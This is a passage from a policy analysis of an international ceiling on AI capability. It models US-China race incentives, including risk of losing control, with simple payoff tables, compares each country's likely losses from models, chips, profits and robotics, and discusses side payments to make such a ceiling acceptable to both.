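A country that expected to fall permanently behind would have reason to act early. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the prediction that states would threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think that, with suitable safeguards, the threat of sabotage could keep the peace as nuclear deterrence has.

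A rival can only sabotage an AI project it knows about, but a large one would be difficult to hide. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that American security probably isn't good enough to stop China from following technical progress inside US projects. It adds that China might misjudge the progress it sees, because many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

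In Sytsma's simulations, acting early matters more than acting forcefully. He assumed that once the leader is five times richer, the follower restricts the leader's access to computing and supply chains. When technology leads were self-reinforcing, even a strong response prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases, compared with 93% when they were not. If governments believe that acting early matters more, they have a motive to strike before they are sure that a threat exists.

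The belief that the first country to build advanced AI will win everything is therefore dangerous even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever a rival builds, instead of trying to win a race. Their strategy does not include a ceiling either.

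Superintelligence could clearly be very useful to a military, but a decisive strategic advantage would require much more. The leader would have to move quickly, keep its models from being stolen, survive sabotage and find a way around nuclear retaliation. Nobody has shown that such an advantage is impossible, and its likelihood depends mostly on the speed of AI progress.

### Why rivals' military gains cancel out

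Military power is largely positional, meaning that its value to one country depends on how much others have. If two countries both make their armies ten times stronger, neither is any safer from the other, whereas a cure for cancer helps patients in both. Estimated losses of growth or medical progress under a ceiling can therefore be added across countries, but estimated losses of military advantage mostly cancel out.

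Suppose that winning a race to superintelligence is worth +10 to a country and losing it is worth −10, compared with a world in which both sides stop. A country whose chance of winning is *w* should then expect

10 × w − 10 × (1 − w)

Suppose two rivals compete for a military advantage worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects zero and gives up nothing if both stop at the ceiling. If one has a 70% chance, it expects 7 − 3 = 4 and gives up 4 if both stop. Its rival expects −4 and so gains 4, which makes their combined loss zero.

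A shared ceiling is less attractive when both sides are optimistic. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each thinks it would give up 4 by accepting the ceiling, although at least one of them must be wrong. Fear of losing reduces the amount a country would give up. If winning were worth only +5 and losing still −10, the country with a 70% chance would give up just 0.5.

Even when a shared ceiling costs nothing, each side may be tempted to break it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the temptation for two countries that can each develop AI carefully or hastily. Haste gives a country a better chance of winning but imposes a cost *c* on both, such as a higher risk of catastrophe. If a careful country has a chance *x* of beating a hasty one, haste pays when

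(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

where A is the value of coming first and B the value of coming second. With A at +10, B at −10 and *x* at 30%, the left side is 4. If *c* is below 4, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had been careful. If *c* is above 4, both can stay careful, provided each trusts the other to do the same.

Abraham and colleagues assume that coming second also has value, because the technology spreads. If B were +5 instead of −10, hurrying would be worthwhile only if *c* were below 1. Copying therefore reduces both the leader's advantage and the incentive to race. Secretly breaking a complete ban would be more tempting than hurrying, because a country that built superintelligence while its rival had stopped would be almost certain to win.

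So far, the example assumes that the winner controls what it builds. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a race will end in victory for one side, loss of control over the AI, or a major war. To include loss of control, suppose it would be worth −50 to each country, since people can recover from a military defeat but not from extinction. The table shows each country's expected value from racing, compared with zero if both stop.

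| Chance that neither controls the system | Country with a 70% chance of beating its rival | Equal rivals | Country with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 5% | +1.3 | −2.5 | −6.3 |
| 10% | −1.4 | −5.0 | −8.6 |
| 20% | −6.8 | −10.0 | −13.2 |

Once the chance of losing control exceeds about 7%, even the side favoured to win does better if both stop. This calculation includes such risks, which the measure of value given up leaves out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

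Aschenbrenner would object that who wins matters to everyone. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and mass surveillance to stay in power forever, so a democratic victory would also benefit people in other countries. This is a strong argument against a ceiling that binds only democracies. A ceiling that dictators also obeyed would prevent the outcome he fears, but he thinks any such treaty would collapse because the incentive to break it would be too great.

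### Defence against third parties

Some military uses of AI could benefit two hostile powers at once, such as stopping terrorists from releasing a virus or criminals from shutting down a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI skilled at hacking and virology could make it much easier for such groups to cause catastrophes, and Aschenbrenner worries about what North Korea's biological weapons programme could do with stolen superintelligence.

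If protection of this kind were worth +2 to each country and only superintelligence could provide it, equal rivals would each give up 2 under a ceiling instead of nothing. If permitted AI could provide three quarters of it, each would give up 0.5. Permitted AI seems able to do much of this work, since finding software flaws and detecting new pathogens are fairly narrow tasks. A ceiling would also keep superintelligence from the groups that make this protection necessary, as long as they obeyed the ceiling or could not build superintelligence themselves.

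A third country that secretly broke the ceiling would be a much greater threat. If there were a 5% chance of this, and both rivals then received the −10 payoff for losing the race, each would have an expected loss of 0.5 under the ceiling. Both would want to detect the project early and stop it, which they could do with existing intelligence services and weapons.

Defences against third parties can upset the balance between rivals. A missile shield that stopped a small North Korean attack might also stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. China would then have reason to treat the shield as a threat, even if the United States had built it only to defend against North Korea.

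## What the United States and China would each give up

If the United States and China accepted the same ceiling on AI capability, their losses of military advantage would mostly cancel out, but one country could lose much more income and medical progress than the other. None of the growth models described so far shows which country that would be, because none simulates the American and Chinese economies separately. A comparison therefore has to start from each country's AI models, money, chips, factories and workers.

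### The American lead in models

American companies have built every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

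The gap looks tiny by other measures. Stanford University's AI Index puts it at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that a later DeepSeek model scored 3% below the best American one on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

A gap of a few percentage points on one test can correspond to a lag of many months, because easy questions no longer separate the models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90% on graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's overall scale implies that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of completing a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of completing. The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro only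 about two months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, but it committed to its tests in advance.

The gap has been especially large in cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. Their assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

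These positions change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that China's lag could grow to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had tightened their defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling aggressively, while several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

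An eight-month lead makes little difference to the economic cost of a long ceiling, though it could be decisive in a military race. Suppose American companies would have reached the forbidden level in January 2030 and Chinese companies eight months later. By January 2040, the United States would have lost ten years of using such AI and China nine years and four months. Under a temporary ceiling that set both countries back by two years, each would lose two years of use regardless of the lead. Any large difference in what they give up must come from how they would use the AI and who would profit from it.

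### Profits and valuations

American investors have much more money at stake in further progress. Stanford's index puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reports that investors value Moonshot at about $31.5 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each. Both American companies are promoting their superior models as they seek to sell shares to the public. A ceiling would let cheaper rivals catch up, so the two companies' shareholders could lose a great deal.

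The loss to the United States as a whole depends on how much of a better model's value its makers would have kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI above the ceiling would be worth $1 trillion a year to the world, that its American makers would keep a fifth of this as profit, and that users in each country would receive a share of the rest in proportion to its GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and China about a sixth, so under the ceiling the United States would lose $400 billion a year and China $133 billion. The American loss would be twice as large relative to GDP. If competition left the makers no profit, the United States would lose $250 billion and China $167 billion, the same share of each country's GDP.

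Competition may already be pushing profits down. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If such models stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the price, American developers will struggle to charge much more, with or without a ceiling. Chinese developers have little profit to lose. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks their industry could lose money until 2030 because of a price war among more than 1,100 language models.

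The example also assumes that Chinese users could buy the American product. American developers restrict access from China, so people there might have to wait until a Chinese company matched it. China would then lose less during the wait, but not afterwards.

### Chips under a ceiling

Much of the American investment in AI has gone into data centres, which would still be useful for running permitted AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter. The leading AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, which suggests plenty of demand besides training frontier models. A ban on superhuman AI would therefore waste few of these chips. A ban on autonomous agents could waste more, since agents are among the largest uses companies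 are building for.

China has far fewer good chips than the United States. In January 2026, Amodei judged it several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin can do roughly 18 to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, depending on the type of work, but it reads data from its memory only about five times as fast. How fast a trained language model runs often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, so China may be at less of a disadvantage in running permitted AI than in training stronger AI.

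A ceiling on ability would also erode the American lead in model quality. In 2025, Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, but that more chips always produced a better model (*Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Once a company reached the ceiling, it could not lawfully use more chips to build a better model, but its rivals' cost of catching up would keep falling. If that cost fell fourfold a year, a Chinese developer with a sixteenth of the computing power the first American developer needed could reach the ceiling about two years later.

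A country with more chips could still run more copies. If companies could use only chips owned in their own country, the United States could run at least ten times as many agents per worker as China. The five American companies' 71% leaves China at most 29%, and China has more than four times as many workers. In practice these companies rent chips to customers abroad, so the real gap would be smaller. Even so, China could match the quality of American AI and still run far fewer copies until it made or bought many more chips.

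A limit on computing operations could instead preserve the American lead in models for a while. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively in some cases, that training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, but only about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. A worldwide version of the Sanders and Casar pause, with its threshold of 10²⁵, would have stopped the two American training runs and allowed the two Chinese ones. But if models already released stayed lawful, other developers could match them only after better methods reduced the computation needed to below the threshold. At Amodei's fourfold rate, this would take about 16 months for a model as good as GPT-5. Newer Chinese models may also exceed the threshold, in which case the pause would no longer restrict mainly American companies.

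### Robots and an ageing workforce

China is much stronger in manufacturing. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China has about four times as many people, so it installed a little over twice as many robots per person. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed there.

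The government wants AI to add to this strength. Its plan for 2026–2030 directs AI research towards physical applications, with robots as the main drivers of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In August 2025, China's State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to have new smart devices and AI agents in use across more than 70% of their intended market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These figures are targets, not evidence of adoption. Similarly, we can infer little about how much work generative AI does for American adults from the fact that 40% of them use it.

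China may need automation more than the United States does because its population is ageing. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) says that robots will be a preferred solution to the resulting labour shortage. Suppose a country's workforce shrinks by 1% a year for 20 years. By RAND's production formula, output would be 12% lower than with a constant workforce, if capital and technology are the same in both cases. Machines that could do the work of the missing 18% of workers would make up the loss.

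But the same formula suggests that ageing raises the value of each machine only slightly. An AI agent that does one worker's job would add about 7% more output after the workforce shrinks than if no workers had been lost. American wages are several times higher than Chinese wages, so replacing a worker could still save more money in the United States. The formula leaves out the important effect that older people need more care just as there are fewer people to provide it.

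China would not need superintelligence to fill most of these jobs, and most factory robots only repeat a programmed task, so a ceiling at superhuman ability would let China pursue most of its plans. Aguirre's limit on autonomy would be much more restrictive because it could forbid versatile robots. It would also conflict with AI Plus wherever the plan relies on unsupervised, general-purpose agents.

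If nobody could sell superhuman AI, companies would compete more on price and on how well they put permitted AI to use. China might do well in that market. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Across the seven tests, its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Chinese companies could combine cheap models with the world's largest market for industrial robots.

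China could gain ground on the United States under a ceiling and still be poorer than it would be without one. Superhuman AI might have designed better robots for Chinese factories too, and China would lose those. China would be better off under the ceiling only if it prevented a larger harm, such as American companies taking over China's export markets or the American military gaining power over China.

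### How the answer depends on the line

The table gives rough judgements of which country would give up more over the next 10 to 15 years, relative to its economy. It leaves out military advantage and the risk that AI causes a catastrophe.

| What the ceiling forbids | Who probably gives up more | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | United States | Its developers are ahead and have more chips for AI researchers and their experiments | Medium |
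| Superhuman AI | United States | Its companies would lose profits from selling the best models | Low to medium |
| Autonomous agents | United States at first, perhaps China later | American companies can run more agents now, while China has more factories to automate and a shrinking workforce | Low |

The judgement on automated research could be wrong because better software is especially useful to a country short of chips. If automated research made AI ten times as efficient, Chinese developers could do as much with their existing chips as they could now do with ten times as many. They might also lose if American research slowed, because they would have fewer new ideas and models to copy. But American developers have more to build on, including Anthropic's partly automated research, and could turn the results into products sooner.

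How much each country would give up by forgoing superhuman AI depends mostly on how much profit American companies could keep. China could also give up more than expected if only superhuman AI could make its robots good enough to replace the workers it is losing.

For now, the United States would probably give up more than China under a ban on agents, because it has the computing power to run more of them and much of its workforce does office jobs that agents could do without robots. If Chinese companies later had enough chips, China could give up more, because agents could also run its factories and control its robots. A ban of only two or three years would probably end before then.

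### Ways to even out the cost

The country that loses less from a ceiling could compensate the one that loses more, which economists call a side payment. Suppose a ceiling would deprive the United States of benefits worth 3 and China of benefits worth 1, and each values the lower risk of catastrophe at 2.5. On balance, China would gain 1.5, but the United States would lose 0.5 and refuse. If China gave the United States something worth between 0.5 and 1.5, both would be better off. China could offer, for example, access to its market or a reliable supply of the minerals that American manufacturers need.

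If a ban on agents hurt China more, the United States would compensate China instead of the reverse. It could offer access to advanced chips, which would let China run more of the AI that the ban permits. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a related incentive, although he meant it to help democracies stay ahead. Democracies would form a coalition, share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would gradually admit other countries that met its standards, including a refusal to use AI for repression.

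Offering China chips in return for its agreement would be risky because it could also use them to exceed the ceiling. Amodei credits export controls with much of the American lead, and he would probably object to giving up that advantage. Renting China computing power in inspected data centres would be safer for the United States, which could cut off access if China cheated. China might reject the offer because its factories would depend on AI that a rival could shut off at any time.

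Medical results would be easier to share. If each country ran 100 large trials and shared the data, both would have the results of 200. The Chinese trial of rentosertib, for example, could produce evidence useful to patients in both countries. Amodei wants members of his coalition to align their rules for approving drugs, and the United States and China could do the same without sharing any advanced AI. Drug companies might lose some profits. Patients would get some benefits sooner, though the ceiling would still delay cures that only superintelligence would find.

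Either country could also take what it was promised and then exceed the agreed limit. They could reduce this risk by exchanging chips, market access or trial data in yearly instalments, with each instalment conditional on inspections of the other country's data centres.
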